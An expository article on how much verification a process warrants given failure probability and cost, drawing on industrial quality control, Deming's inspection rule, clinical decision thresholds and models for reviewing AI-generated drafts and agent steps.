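# Matching checks to risk: how failure probability and failure cost set how much verification a process needs

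## Failures, checks and the basic claim

Verification means checking work for faults before or while people rely on it. Factories measure parts, a second engineer reviews a bridge design, and a pharmacist reads a prescription before filling it. Checking takes money or time, so nobody checks everything as thoroughly as they could. In decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, the right amount of checking depends on how often the work goes wrong and how much is lost when it does.

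Suppose a hospital department has an AI assistant draft a memo moving a weekly meeting to another room and a table of antibiotic doses for patients with failing kidneys. A mistake in the memo sends a few people to the wrong room. A mistake in the table can leave an infection untreated or poison a patient, and AI systems do make mistakes of that kind. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested the free versions of six AI systems on three such dosing questions between July and September 2025. Agreement with the published literature averaged 63%, ranging from 28% for the weakest system to 94% for the strongest. In one answer, about a ten-kilogram toddler, the system calculated the drug's clearance correctly but recommended 320 to 400 mg a day, when the literature supports 800 to 1,200 mg. Newer models have since replaced those systems, so the percentages are dated. But almost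 everyone would still check the table more carefully than the memo, even if the assistant were equally likely to make a mistake in either.

Manufacturers have long faced this problem. Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories sketched the first modern chart for monitoring a production line in 1924, according to *How did Statistical Quality Control Begin?* by the US standards institute, NIST. Dodge and Romig's *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929) used probability theory to protect buyers of factory goods "with a minimum of inspection expense". The Second World War gave such sampling plans a large boost, according to *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982). Graded safety standards now use similar reasoning. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends that nuclear regulators match the rigour of their oversight to both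 the likelihood and the severity of what could go wrong.

### The terms

A *process* is whatever produces the work, such as a factory line, a design office, a clinician or an AI system. Its *failure probability*, p, is the chance that an item it produces is faulty before any check. The same process can have a different p for different kinds of work, so a good record on memos is weak evidence that its dosage tables will be correct.

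The *failure cost*, L, is the average loss when someone uses a faulty item without finding the fault. It is an average because a fault can cause a failure in some uses and lie dormant in others. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, and a fault as its cause. For example, if one row of the dosage table is wrong but no patient ever needs that row, the fault causes no loss.

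A *check* is any step that looks for faults before or during use, such as a test, a review, an inspection, a second reading or a proof. Its cost, c, may include delay or even the loss of the item being checked. In the Second World War, for example, testing every bullet would have left none to ship (NIST, *What is Acceptance Sampling?*). *Oversight* means the whole arrangement of checks on a process, together with the power to stop, correct or reject its output.

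A check can miss a real fault or report one that does not exist. The *detection probability*, d, is the chance that a check finds a fault that is present, so the chance of a miss is 1 − d. A *false alarm* is a report of a fault in a sound item. Which mistake is worse depends on the stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of a suspected defect in an aircraft engine, where flying with a defective engine is far worse than delaying a flight for a sound one. Within science itself, however, researchers usually guard more against reporting an effect that does not exist than against missing one that does.

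The *residual failure probability* is the chance that an item is still faulty after all the checks. If p is 5%, a check finds 80% of faults, and someone correctly repairs every fault it finds, the residual failure probability is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%. Discarding the items found to be faulty instead of repairing them raises it to about 1.04%, because the same number of missed faults remain among fewer items.

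### Expected loss

Multiplying p by L gives the *expected loss*, the average loss per item over many items of the same kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces the use of "risk" for this product to an American reactor safety study of 1975, and reports that it is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines. The European Union's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as "the combination of" the probability of harm and its severity, but does not specify multiplying them.

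Invented figures for the two hospital documents illustrate the effect of multiplying failure probability by failure cost. Both documents have the same failure probability, and the same $40 check is available for each.

| | Room-change memo | Dosage table |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability, p | 5% | 5% |
| Failure cost, L | $200 | $500,000 |
| Expected loss with no check | $10 | $25,000 |
| Expected loss after a check that finds 80% of faults | $2 | $5,000 |
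| Loss avoided by the check | $8 | $20,000 |
| Cost of the check | $40 | $40 |

Checking the memo wastes $32 on average. Checking the table saves nearly $20,000, and the remaining $5,000 of expected loss may justify a second check. Failure probability matters in the same way as failure cost. If an assistant got half its memos wrong, the expected loss per memo would be $100. The check would remove $80 of that, so even the memo would be worth checking. The *break-even probability*, at which the check just pays for itself, is somewhere between 5% and 50%. The section "When a single check is worth its cost" gives the derivation.

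### The argument and its premises

The basic claim is that checking should rise with both p and L. As an argument it has four premises:

1. Whoever decides on the checks knows the failure probability well enough.
2. One scale can hold all the costs of a failure.
3. Each check removes a known share of the faults that reach it, whatever other checks have missed.
4. The process behaves the same whether or not anyone checks it.

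Under the first two assumptions, the expected loss p × L is a definite amount. Under the third, a check removes a share d of that loss, so the check is worth p × d × L. The fourth ensures that adding the check does not change p. The value of a check therefore grows in proportion to both p and L while its cost stays the same, so more checks become worth adding as either one rises. Because only the product p × L matters, a process that fails a tenth as often, but whose failures cost ten times as much, warrants the same checking.

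How fast should checking rise? Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, work this out for a person reviewing AI drafts who can spend any amount of time on each. In their model every further hour of review removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, at a rate κ. If an hour of the reviewer's attention costs θ, then r hours of review leave a total expected cost of

θr + pL·e^(−κr)

and the r that makes this smallest is

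r = (1/κ) · ln(κpL/θ)

or zero where that expression is negative. So there is a threshold, p = θ/(κL), below which a draft should go through unread. Take κ = 2, L = 10 and θ = 1. The threshold is then 5%. A draft with a 10% chance of error deserves about 21 minutes, and one with a 20% chance about 42. Above the threshold each doubling of p, or of L, adds the same 21 minutes. The basic claim holds in this model, but the increase is much slower than proportional: a failure cost a thousand times higher calls for about three and a half more hours of review, nowhere near a thousand times as many.

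Actual reviewers may not follow such a smooth curve. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test in which one AI model reviewed drafts by another, knowing the error rate and how much time each lookup and each escaped error would take up. Looking up a line counted as 3 minutes, and an escaped error as 10 hours. Nine lookups covered every line, so a full check saved more time on average than it took at error rates above 27/600, or 4.5%. The reviewer checked more as the error rate rose, but 96% of its reviews made either no lookups or all nine, with the switch from none to nine coming between error rates of 2% and 5%. The experiment's figures suggest that this all-or-nothing approach was probably a mistake. A single lookup caught 32% of faulty drafts, so at a 5% error rate it saved 9.6 minutes of expected loss for 3 minutes of work, a net gain of 6.6 minutes. The full check saved 30 minutes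 for 27 minutes of work, a net gain of 3. The 32% comes from only 25 faulty drafts, so the comparison is rough. The experiment does not directly apply to human reviewers.

Each premise can fail. Strictly speaking, the first is almost never true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, probabilities are known only in textbook cases such as fair dice and coins, and treating them as known elsewhere is a simplification we choose to make. This simplification is harmless for a component with a long, well-documented service record, but much harder to justify for a new type of component, where the number is an expert's guess. "Aviation: when the failure probability is too small to measure" tests the premise where failures are too rare to count, and "How often AI-generated work fails" tests it where the process keeps changing.

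The $500,000 in the example depends on the second premise. It combines the cost of treatment, compensation and the harm to a patient, and people who agree on every fact could still choose very different figures. Analysts often measure the severity of an accident in deaths, which avoids putting a price on a life but leaves out injuries and all other losses. The section "What counts as the cost of a failure" covers these choices.

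The third premise probably causes most of the practical trouble. If three safety valves in one factory hall each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, multiplication gives a one in a billion chance that all three fail together. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, a single fire could destroy all three, or the same maintenance mistake could damage them. Multiplying is valid only for *independent checks*, those whose misses are unrelated. Two reviewers with the same training may well overlook the same error. For certain biometric systems, the AI Act requires at least two competent people to verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The more their misses overlap, the less the second person adds.

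The share of faults that a check removes is also not always known, or even fixed. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) studies AI-generated summaries and descriptions that a reviewer can inspect only in part. The probability that the whole text is reliable, once the inspected part has passed, depends on the text's length. If a text makes 20 claims and one is false, a reviewer who checks 5 at random has a 25% chance of checking the false one. That chance drops to 5% if the text makes 100 claims, one of them false, and the reviewer still checks 5. "How many checks, and how often" covers what follows when the third premise holds, and "Structural engineering: reliability targets and independent design checks" and "Medicine: how much a second check catches" compare it with practice.

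As for the fourth, a draftsman who knows that a colleague will reread everything may take less care or more. Either response changes p, but the calculation used the value from before the check was added. "When the producer reacts to being checked" examines both responses.

### Checking, preventing faults and limiting damage

Checking is one of three ways to reduce the expected loss. With one check, and ignoring the cost of that check, the expected loss is p × (1 − d) × L. Prevention lowers p, better checking raises d, and damage limitation lowers L. For the dosage table, prevention might mean having the assistant copy doses from a maintained drug reference instead of writing them itself. A pharmacist's review of the table is a check. An infusion pump with a fixed upper limit on the dose would limit the damage from an overdose the pharmacist missed.

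Halving any of the three factors halves the expected loss, so in principle the money should go wherever a halving is cheapest. The choices also affect one another. A pump limit that cuts L or a better assistant makes the pharmacist's review less valuable. When nearly every item from a process is faulty, inspecting each one reveals little new, and the money is usually better spent on fixing the process.

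Avižienis and colleagues argue that a dependable system needs fault prevention, fault removal and fault tolerance, because each is imperfect. Some faults get past prevention, so someone has to look for them. The search misses some, and a repair can introduce a new fault, so Avižienis and colleagues recommend repeating the verification after every correction. The system must therefore be able to keep working with some faults present. Neglecting the last line of defence can undo good work on the earlier ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is the *Titanic*, where building better early barriers helped little because the lifeboats got too little attention.

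In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) draw a related distinction for AI systems between control, which aims to prevent failures, and oversight, which in their usage mainly detects and remedies them. They argue that oversight is worthless without the ability to detect failures, so having a person in the loop isn't enough to show that oversight works. They also accept that some uses, arguably including a text-based adventure game, need neither. When a mistake is easy to reverse, checking can wait until afterwards. For example, a bank that catches a fraudulent transfer in time can take the money back.

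## When a single check is worth its cost

Suppose a design office sends drawings of machined parts to a workshop. If the workshop makes a batch from a faulty drawing, the firm has to scrap parts worth $10,000. Having a colleague check the drawing first costs $50.

Suppose that the check finds every fault and that correcting one costs nothing. Sending out a drawing unchecked then costs p × L on average, while checking it costs c, so the check pays when

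p > c/L

For the drawings, this break-even probability is 50/10,000, or 0.5%. An office that gets 2% of its drawings wrong loses an average of $200 on each unchecked drawing, so the $50 check saves it an average of $150. An office that gets 0.1% wrong would spend $50 to avoid an average loss of $10.

### Misses, repairs and false alarms

Real checks miss some faults. Such a check is worth only pdL, so it pays when

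p > c/(dL)

If the colleague finds 90% of faults, the threshold rises to 0.56%. By the same formula, the hospital's room-change memo is worth checking if more than 25% of such memos are wrong, and its dosage table if more than 0.01% (one in ten thousand) of such tables are wrong. A colleague who found only half of the faults would raise the threshold for drawings to 1%, but the check would still be worth making in an office that gets 5% of them wrong.

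Correcting a fault also costs something. If a senior designer has to redraw the part for R = $400, each fault found saves L − R instead of L, and the check pays when

p > c/(d(L − R))

That moves the threshold only slightly, to 0.58%, because $400 is small compared with $10,000. When the repair costs nearly as much as the failure, the threshold rises sharply because finding the fault saves little.

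The last correction is for false alarms. Suppose the colleague reports a fault in a fraction f of the sound drawings, and each false alarm causes needless work costing F. Sound drawings make up 1 − p of the total, so the average gain from a check is pd(L − R) − (1 − p)fF − c. It is positive when

p > (c + fF)/(d(L − R) + fF)

With a false-alarm rate f of 5% and a $400 redraw after every alarm, the threshold is 0.81%. False alarms raise the threshold more than misses and repair costs combined, because almost every drawing is sound at such low failure probabilities. Out of 10,000 drawings at the threshold, 81 are faulty. The colleague finds about 73 of them but also raises about 496 false alarms.

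### Inspect everything or nothing

In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), the statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a form of the break-even rule for parts arriving at a factory from a supplier. SPC for Excel's training article *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) defines k1 as the cost of inspecting one part and k2 as the cost of dismantling, repairing and retesting a finished product that contains a defective part. The cheapest policy is to inspect nothing if the average fraction defective, p, is below k1/k2, and to inspect every part if p is above k1/k2.

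This is the formula for a perfect check with repair costs, in different notation. A defective part needs replacing whether the factory finds it early or late, so the replacement cost cancels out. The extra cost of finding it late is k2, which corresponds to L − R.

One of Deming's examples is a television maker that paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit. Repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30, so testing was worthwhile only if more than 1% of circuits were defective. The actual rate was 0.015%, and with 60 circuits in a set, the company was wasting nearly $18 per television. For a department store, however, full inspection was worthwhile. Inspecting a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake further down the line cost $500, so the break-even mistake rate was 0.05%. Mistakes occurred in 0.1% of transactions, so the store did best by inspecting all of them.

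The cheapest policy is to inspect either every part or none. Inspecting one more part changes the expected cost by k1 − p × k2, and with a constant p that amount is the same for every part in the delivery. Inspecting a fifth of the parts therefore produces a fifth of the saving or loss from inspecting them all. SPC for Excel suggests trying this with a pack of cards in which the clubs are defective, so p is 25%. When an inspection costs $1 and a late repair $10, obtaining fifteen good cards costs about $20 with full inspection and about $42 with none. When they cost $2 and $5, break-even is at 40%, and the fifteen cards cost about $40 with full inspection and less than $30 with none.

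The rule assumes that there is only one kind of part to consider, that the factory tests the final product before shipping it, that the product fails this test if and only if the part is defective, and that replacement parts are available. Because the final test keeps defective parts from reaching customers, k2 is an ordinary repair cost. A factory without such a test would have to estimate the cost of defects after the product ships, which is much harder.

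The fifth and most important condition is that the supplier's process must be in statistical control, meaning that p stays constant and results vary only by chance. *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* (Deming, 1971) describes such a process. Twenty workers did the same operation, and their defect rates over a week varied around 2% by no more than chance would explain, so singling out the worker with the highest rate would have achieved nothing.

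### Why a sample can be useless

When p is constant, inspecting a sample doesn't help you decide whether to inspect the rest. The statistician Alexander Mood proved in 1943 that the number of defective items in a random sample is, in this case, independent of the number in the uninspected remainder.

Barnett (1991), in *The Validity of Sampling Theory*, goes through the proof. Take a lot of N items, draw n of them at random, and write r for the number of defectives in the sample and s for the number in the remaining m = N − n. C(n, r) stands for the number of ways of choosing r items out of n. The chance that the whole lot contains r + s defectives is

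C(N, r + s) · p^(r+s) · (1 − p)^(N−r−s)

Given that total, the chance that exactly r of them fall in the sample is

C(n, r) · C(m, s) / C(N, r + s)

Multiplying the two expressions cancels C(N, r + s), and what remains splits into two factors:

[C(n, r) · p^r · (1 − p)^(n−r)] × [C(m, s) · p^s · (1 − p)^(m−s)]

The left-hand factor involves only the sample and the right-hand factor only the remainder, so learning r does not change the probabilities for s. The items behave like tosses of a coin whose bias is already known, where ten heads in a row do not change the probability of heads on the eleventh toss.

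Mood's result rules out only one practice, using the sample to decide whether to inspect the rest of the lot. Barnett was answering an article that wrongly concluded that a sample contains no information about its lot. It does contain some, because the lot includes the sample. With a 3% defect rate, a lot of 1,000 and a sample of 100 containing r defectives, the expected number of defectives in the lot is 27 + r. Finding eight in the sample raises the estimate for the lot from 30 to 35, but the estimate for the other 900 items stays at 27.

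An example in Brown and Rutemiller's *Tables for Determining Expected Cost Per Unit under MIL-STD-105D Single Sampling Schemes* (1974) shows why a cost comparison should include the option of not inspecting. Their manufacturer has a steady defect rate of 4% and must submit lots of 100 items to the US military's standard sampling plans. Screening a whole lot costs $1.20 per item. Replacing a defective item found during screening costs $10, and a defective item found later costs $30. They calculate an average cost of $1.36 per item under the plan designed for 4% quality and $1.60 under full inspection, and conclude that sampling saves money. But inspecting nothing would cost less than either, at 0.04 × $30, or $1.20 per item. The 4% defect rate is also below the break-even rate, which is 1.20/(30 − 10), or 6%. One stricter plan in their comparison costs slightly less than no inspection, at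 $1.18, but only because they allow $600 for a shutdown that includes inspecting ten lots. At their own screening price, inspecting those 1,000 items would cost $1,200.

### When a sample pays

Sampling is worth doing when p might change. In 1982 the industrial engineers Case and Keats compared five assumptions about how defectives vary from one lot to the next, and found that sampling is "useless and inappropriate" if p is constant. If p differs between lots, a bad sample is evidence that the lot was made while p was high, and that the rest of it is bad too.

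Suppose a factory receives parts in lots of 1,000. Inspecting a part costs $1 and repairing a defective one later costs $100, so inspection breaks even when 1% of parts are defective. Nine lots in ten come from a healthy process and have 0.1% defective parts, while the tenth comes from a process that has gone wrong and has 5%. The average defect rate is therefore 0.59%. The factory inspects 50 parts from each lot, then the other 950 if any of the 50 is defective.

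| Average cost per lot | p always 0.59% | p is 0.1% or 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect nothing | $590 | $590 |
| Inspect everything | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Inspect 50, then the rest if any is defective | $710 | $297 |

The sampling plan loses $120 per lot when p is constant but saves $293 per lot when p varies around the same average. When p varies, the sample catches 92% of the bad lots and triggers a needless full inspection of only 5% of the good ones.

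Brown and Rutemiller describe the purpose of sampling as guarding against sudden increases in p. That purpose best explains the rules of the military standard, under which each lot's results are evidence about the process as well as grounds for accepting or rejecting the lot. Inspection starts at a normal level. After ten accepted lots in a row with few defectives in total, the inspector may move to smaller samples. If two of the last five lots fail, inspection tightens, usually by allowing fewer defectives in a sample of the same size. Five accepted lots in a row restore the normal level. If ten lots are inspected at the tightened level without five acceptances in a row, sampling stops, because by then the process itself needs attention.

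Deming's rule needs the same kind of monitoring. SPC for Excel warns that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is in control. Papadakis, who supervised inspection technology in manufacturing, reviewed several practical cases in 1985 and found that the rule matched what the factories did, and that full inspection had saved money where the rule called for it. The hope was to improve each process until full inspection could stop, but in several cases that had not happened over a long period, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

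At very low defect rates, inspecting a sample does little to protect production. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, considers a buyer who receives 1,000 parts a day and has found three defectives in the last million. If the supplier hasn't changed, the next delivery has a 99.6% chance of containing no defectives. Inspecting 260 of the parts and finding no defectives raises that to 99.7%, and reaching 99.9% takes 760. A sample can still raise an alarm, however. Baudin would treat a single defective as strong evidence that the supplier's process has shifted, and would then inspect everything until the buyer regains confidence. If the buyer found every defective, an unchanged supplier would trigger this about once in 250 deliveries, which seems a tolerable rate of false alarms. But he prefers gauges and mistake-proofing devices built into the production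 process. These check every part without extra labour or delay, so c is close to zero and the break-even probability falls with it.

All of this assumes that p and the costs are known. Puntel (1995), in *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden*, a master's thesis about a maker of car air-conditioning compressors, objects that they seldom are known. Someone has to inspect a fair number of parts to estimate p before deciding whether to inspect, and then has to do it again in case p has changed. Estimating k2 takes data from several departments, and two slightly different lists of costs can give completely different answers. An analyst in doubt will tend to overstate k2, so full inspection becomes the habit. Puntel also remarks that Mood's theorem should count against control charts, which critics of sampling recommend, just as much as against sampling plans. That seems right,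 but both can be defended in the same way, because people use them to find out whether p is still constant, and the theorem applies only if it is.

### What a result could change

Mood's theorem is a case of a general principle about the *value of information*. A check is worth the expected cost of the best action without it, minus the expected cost when the best action can be chosen after seeing the result. If the same action is best whatever the result, the check is worth nothing, however accurate it is. For the constant-p factory, no sample could change what to do with the remaining parts.

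The classic account of when a check is worth its cost comes from medicine. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer consider a doctor who suspects a disease and can withhold treatment, treat at once, or order a test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

With no test available, the doctor needs one threshold. Let B be the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H the net harm of treating one who does not. Treating is better when pB is larger than (1 − p)H, where p is now the probability of disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the resulting threshold as

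1/(1 + B/H)

If treating a sick patient does nine times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm, the doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease exceeds 10%. Suppose the probability is 40%, and a test would raise it to 80% if positive or lower it to 25% if negative. The test is informative, but it is a waste because both probabilities are above 10% and the doctor will treat either way.

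A test is therefore worth doing only when the probability of disease falls in a middle range. Below what Pauker and Kassirer call the "testing" threshold, disease is so unlikely that testing isn't worth its risks, and the doctor should withhold treatment. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, disease is so likely that the doctor should treat without testing. Both thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of the treatment. A riskier test narrows the range by raising the lower threshold and lowering the upper one.

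Doctors have made limited use of this model. Djulbegovic and colleagues call it one of the most important advances in medical decision-making, but report that clinicians have often found its treatment thresholds implausibly far from the ones they use. Part of the reason may be that people do not simply minimise expected loss. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that misuse also contributes. The formula requires the probability of disease and the value of the outcomes to be independent. When the diagnosis is the event that treatment should prevent, such as a recurrent blood clot, that event can be counted twice. They propose assuming that the underlying condition is certain and calculating how high the risk of the event must be to justify treatment. This gives the c/(dL) rule with harm in place of cost. For example, if treatment harms 2% of patients, prevents 80% of recurrences, and the two outcomes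 are equally bad, it is worthwhile when the untreated risk exceeds 0.02/0.8, or 2.5%.

The same mistake is easy to make with checks. L already accounts for harmless faults. Someone who also reduces p because half of all faults are harmless counts those faults twice and will check too little.

### When to redo the work unchecked

Translated into the terms of the design office, withholding treatment corresponds to using the drawing as it is, and treating corresponds to having the senior designer redraw it. Redrawing has so far followed only from a failed check. But the office could also skip the check and redraw everything. Assume that a redrawn part is always right, and leave false alarms aside. The three options then have these expected costs:

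- use the drawing unchecked: pL
- check it, and redraw it if the check finds a fault: c + pdR + p(1 − d)L
- redraw it without checking: R

With a perfect check, d is 1 and the middle option costs 50 + 400p. This is less than the 10,000p cost of using the drawing unchecked when p > 50/9,600, or about 0.5%. It is less than the $400 cost of redrawing everything when p < 350/400, or 87.5%. At that upper limit, one drawing in eight is sound, so the check saves an average of $50 in redrawing, which equals its cost.

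If the colleague finds only 90% of faults, the middle option costs 50 + 360p + 1,000p, where the last term is the loss from the faults that get through. The lower limit barely changes and is now 50/8,640, or 0.58%. The upper limit falls sharply, to about 26%, because 50 + 1,360p is less than 400 only when p is below 350/1,360.

| Failure probability, p | Use unchecked | Perfect check | Check that finds 90% | Redraw everything |
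|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $20 | $51 | $53 | $400 |
| 1% | $100 | $54 | $64 | $400 |
| 4% | $400 | $66 | $104 | $400 |
| 20% | $2,000 | $130 | $322 | $400 |
| 50% | $5,000 | $250 | $730 | $400 |
| 90% | $9,000 | $410 | $1,274 | $400 |

So the value of a check rises with p until p = R/L, here 4%, where using the drawing unchecked has the same expected cost as redrawing it. (Pauker and Kassirer's treatment threshold gives the same 4%, with B = $9,600 and H = $400.) At that point the 90% check saves about $296. Above 4%, the alternative to checking is a fixed $400 redraw, while the check lets through more faults as p rises, so the saving shrinks and reaches zero at 26%.

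If p is above about 29%, the 90% check is worthless even if it is free. At p = 30%, a drawing that has passed still has a 4.1% chance of being faulty. Using it would cost $411 on average, slightly more than the $400 cost of redrawing it, so the office should redraw it anyway. False alarms can also make the check worthless when p is very low. If the colleague wrongly flags 5% of sound drawings and p is 0.2%, a flagged drawing has only a 3.5% chance of being faulty, so ignoring the flag costs $348 on average, while acting on it costs $400. In practice someone would take a second look before doing either, and repeated checks need a separate calculation.

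Higher stakes make the range for an imperfect check lower, which is less obvious. The general upper limit is

p < (R − c)/(dR + (1 − d)L)

A perfect check is worth using up to a failure rate of 87.5%, whatever a failure costs. With the 90% check, raising L from $10,000 to $100,000 lowers that limit from 26% to 3.4%. For an office that gets 5% of its drawings wrong, checking costs $118 on average at the lower stakes and is the best choice. At the higher stakes it costs $568, so the office should redraw everything for $400 instead. When reliable replacement is available, checking should therefore rise with p and L only up to a point. That point depends heavily on d, which researchers have measured directly in medicine.

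The upper limit of 26% assumes that the senior designer's drawings are always right. If 1% of them are wrong, a redraw costs $400 plus $100 of expected loss, and the limit rises to 31%. If only the original designer is available to redraw the part, and is just as likely to get it wrong again, redrawing without a check does not reduce the risk of failure.

Deming cautioned that such a calculation gives the best choice only under existing conditions, and that sometimes "we may be smart to use some dynamite and alter the conditions". In one case, the calculated ideal workload was 60 items a day per inspector, but the company could hardly have found enough inspectors to work at that rate, or room for them. The statistician instead proposed better controls for supervision and changes to the physical conditions. After a trial period, the recalculated ideal workload was three times higher.

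Another of Deming's cases concerned a skilled worker who printed the figures on the dials of instruments made by 100 others. Each spoiled dial was expensive because she printed it after the instrument had been calibrated. The manager was sure that she could have printed every dial correctly. But her weekly count of defectives was in statistical control, and Deming concluded that she could not lower it by working as she did. The manager could accept that rate or start developing a different operation.

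## How many checks, and how often

Suppose the design office now draws a part for a pressure vessel, and a faulty drawing would cost the firm $1,000,000. A check still costs $50, but each colleague finds only 80% of faults. If 1% of drawings are faulty, one check cuts the expected loss from $10,000 to $2,000. Having the senior designer redraw the part for $400 would still be much cheaper, as long as the new drawing is always right. But the office could also ask a second colleague to check the drawing, and then a third.

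Assume that the checks are independent and that someone correctly repairs every fault they find. By the time the nth check starts, the earlier ones have each let through a share 1 − d of the faults that reached them, so the drawing is still faulty with probability p(1 − d)^(n−1). The nth check finds a share d of what is left. It pays while

p(1 − d)^(n−1) · d · L > c

At p = 1%, the first check avoids $8,000 of expected loss, the second $1,600, the third $320 and the fourth $64. A fifth would avoid only $12.80 and cost $50, so the office should stop at four. Four checks, occasional redraws and the remaining expected loss total $220 a drawing, which is less than the cost of redrawing everything.

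If 10% of drawings are faulty, the fifth check avoids $128 and the sixth only $25.60, so five checks are worth making. A process that fails ten times as often needs one more check. In general the best number is

ln(pdL/c) / ln(1/(1 − d))

rounded up. With checks that find 80% of faults, each fivefold rise in p or L adds one check, and a thousandfold rise adds four or five.

False alarms raise the cost of every check. If each colleague also flags 5% of the correct drawings, and each false alarm leads to a needless $400 redraw, a check costs about $70. The fourth check is then no longer worth its cost at p = 1%, though the fifth still is at p = 10%. The assumption that checks are independent matters more than false alarms do, because colleagues who tend to overlook the same faults miss more of them than this arithmetic predicts (see "Medicine: how much a second check catches").

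Whether the office should fix the number of checks in advance depends on whether the first results help predict how many errors remain. *Stopping rules for proofreading* considers a manuscript with an unknown number of misprints, where each reading costs a fixed amount and so does each misprint left at the end. If the number of misprints follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare and unrelated events, it is best to fix the number of readings beforehand. Finding many misprints on the first reading is then no reason to add another, because the number found is independent of the number left. Mood's theorem gave the same result for samples from a steady factory process. If authors differ greatly in how careful they are, the first reading does help predict how many misprints remain, just as a sample is informative when p differs between lots.

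### The target does not depend on p

The number of checks changes with p, but the quality of the drawings that leave the office hardly does.

| Failure probability, p | Faulty drawings per million before checking | Checks worth making | Faulty drawings per million after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2 | 40 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 4 | 16 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 5 | 32 |
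| 50% | 500,000 | 6 | 32 |

Another check is worthwhile only while the probability of a remaining fault is above c/(dL), or 62.5 in a million. The last worthwhile check starts above that threshold and misses a fifth of the remaining faults. The residual failure probability is therefore between 12.5 and 62.5 in a million, however high it was at the start.

The jumps disappear if the office can buy checking effort in any amount, as in Bartolucci and Vivo's model of a person reviewing AI drafts. If an effort s misses a fault with probability e^(−αs) and costs c per unit, the total expected cost is

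cs + pL·e^(−αs)

It is smallest when one more unit of effort costs exactly what it saves, c = αpL·e^(−αs), which gives

s = (1/α) · ln(αpL/c)

The residual failure probability is p·e^(−αs), and substituting the best s makes it

c/(αL)

in which p no longer appears. In the reviewer example, drafts that start with a 10% or a 20% chance of error both end up with a 5% chance. For the pressure vessel, measuring effort in checks makes α equal to ln 5, or about 1.61, and the residual failure probability is 31 in a million.

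So the failure cost and the check cost set the target reliability, and p only determines how much work it takes to get there. Under this model, it is a mistake for a manager to hold a designer with a poor record to a lower standard because reaching the usual one would take too long, or to a higher standard than everyone else. The poor record justifies more checking to reach the same standard. The exception is work that is already more reliable than the target, which needs no checking and stays at p. Structural codes publish targets of this kind, which "Structural engineering: reliability targets and independent design checks" compares with the formula.

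The exponential is a standard assumption in the theory of searching for a hidden object, which Koopman began developing in 1946, according to *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans* (2022). It assumes that in each hour, a searcher finds the same fraction of what is still hidden. That seems reasonable for faults scattered through a long document, but less so for a single subtle error that a tired reader has already missed twice.

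### When p is wrong or the target comes first

Because effort depends on the logarithm of p, a moderate error in estimating p does little harm. Excluding repair costs, an office that believes p is 1% when it is really 10% makes four checks instead of five, which costs an average of $78 more per drawing. Larger errors cost much more when the office underestimates p than when it overestimates it, so if p is in doubt, it is cheaper to assume that it is high. An office that believes p is 0.1% when it is really 10% makes two checks and loses an extra $3,818 per drawing, while one that believes p is 10% when it is really 0.1% makes three needless checks, at a net cost of $110.

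Software testers have a version of the logarithmic rule for deciding when to release a program. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, credit it to Goel and Okumoto, who published it in 1980. If a program starts with about a faults, testing finds them at rate b, each costs c₁ to remove before release and c₂ afterwards, and testing costs c₃ per unit of time, the best moment to release is

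t = (1/b) · ln(ab(c₂ − c₁)/c₃)

The expected number of faults left at release is then c₃/(b(c₂ − c₁)), which does not depend on how many there were at the start.

Nagaraju and Fiondella tried the rule on a real record of 397 software faults, assuming costs of $100 for a fault removed in testing, $15,000 for one removed later and $20 per unit of testing time. With the model fitted to the complete record, the rule gave a release time that cost 3.9% more than the best possible choice. But nobody has the complete record when deciding whether to release, so they also refitted the model at regular intervals as the faults came in. The rule then first recommended release less than halfway to the true best moment, at a cost 21% above the minimum, probably because the early data made the program look less faulty than it was. Waiting until the recommendation had held for 20 more intervals reduced the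 excess to about 5%. Releasing too early is the more expensive error, but the percentages may not carry over to other programs, because this is a single data set and the calculation assumes that no faults existed beyond the 397.

Sometimes a contract or a regulator fixes the target, and the only question is how many checks will reach it. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, treats checks that accept or reject a piece of work, with rejected work done again from scratch. Let Λ be the chance that a check accepts correct work divided by the chance that it accepts wrong work. Each independent check multiplies the odds that accepted work is correct by Λ. To bring a failure probability of p down to δ therefore takes at least

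[ln((1 − δ)/δ) − ln((1 − p)/p)] / ln Λ

checks. A check that finds 80% of faults and raises no false alarms has a Λ of 5, so going from 10% to one in 10,000 takes five checks. If Λ is 1, acceptance says nothing about correctness, and no number of such checks will help.

Long tasks need stricter targets because one wrong step can spoil everything after it. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analyses AI agents, which carry out a task through many successive calls to a language model. It shows that the number of checks per step needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Suppose 5% of steps go wrong and the whole task may fail at most 1% of the time. With the same 80% check, a task of 100 steps needs four checks per step, and a task of 10,000 steps needs seven.

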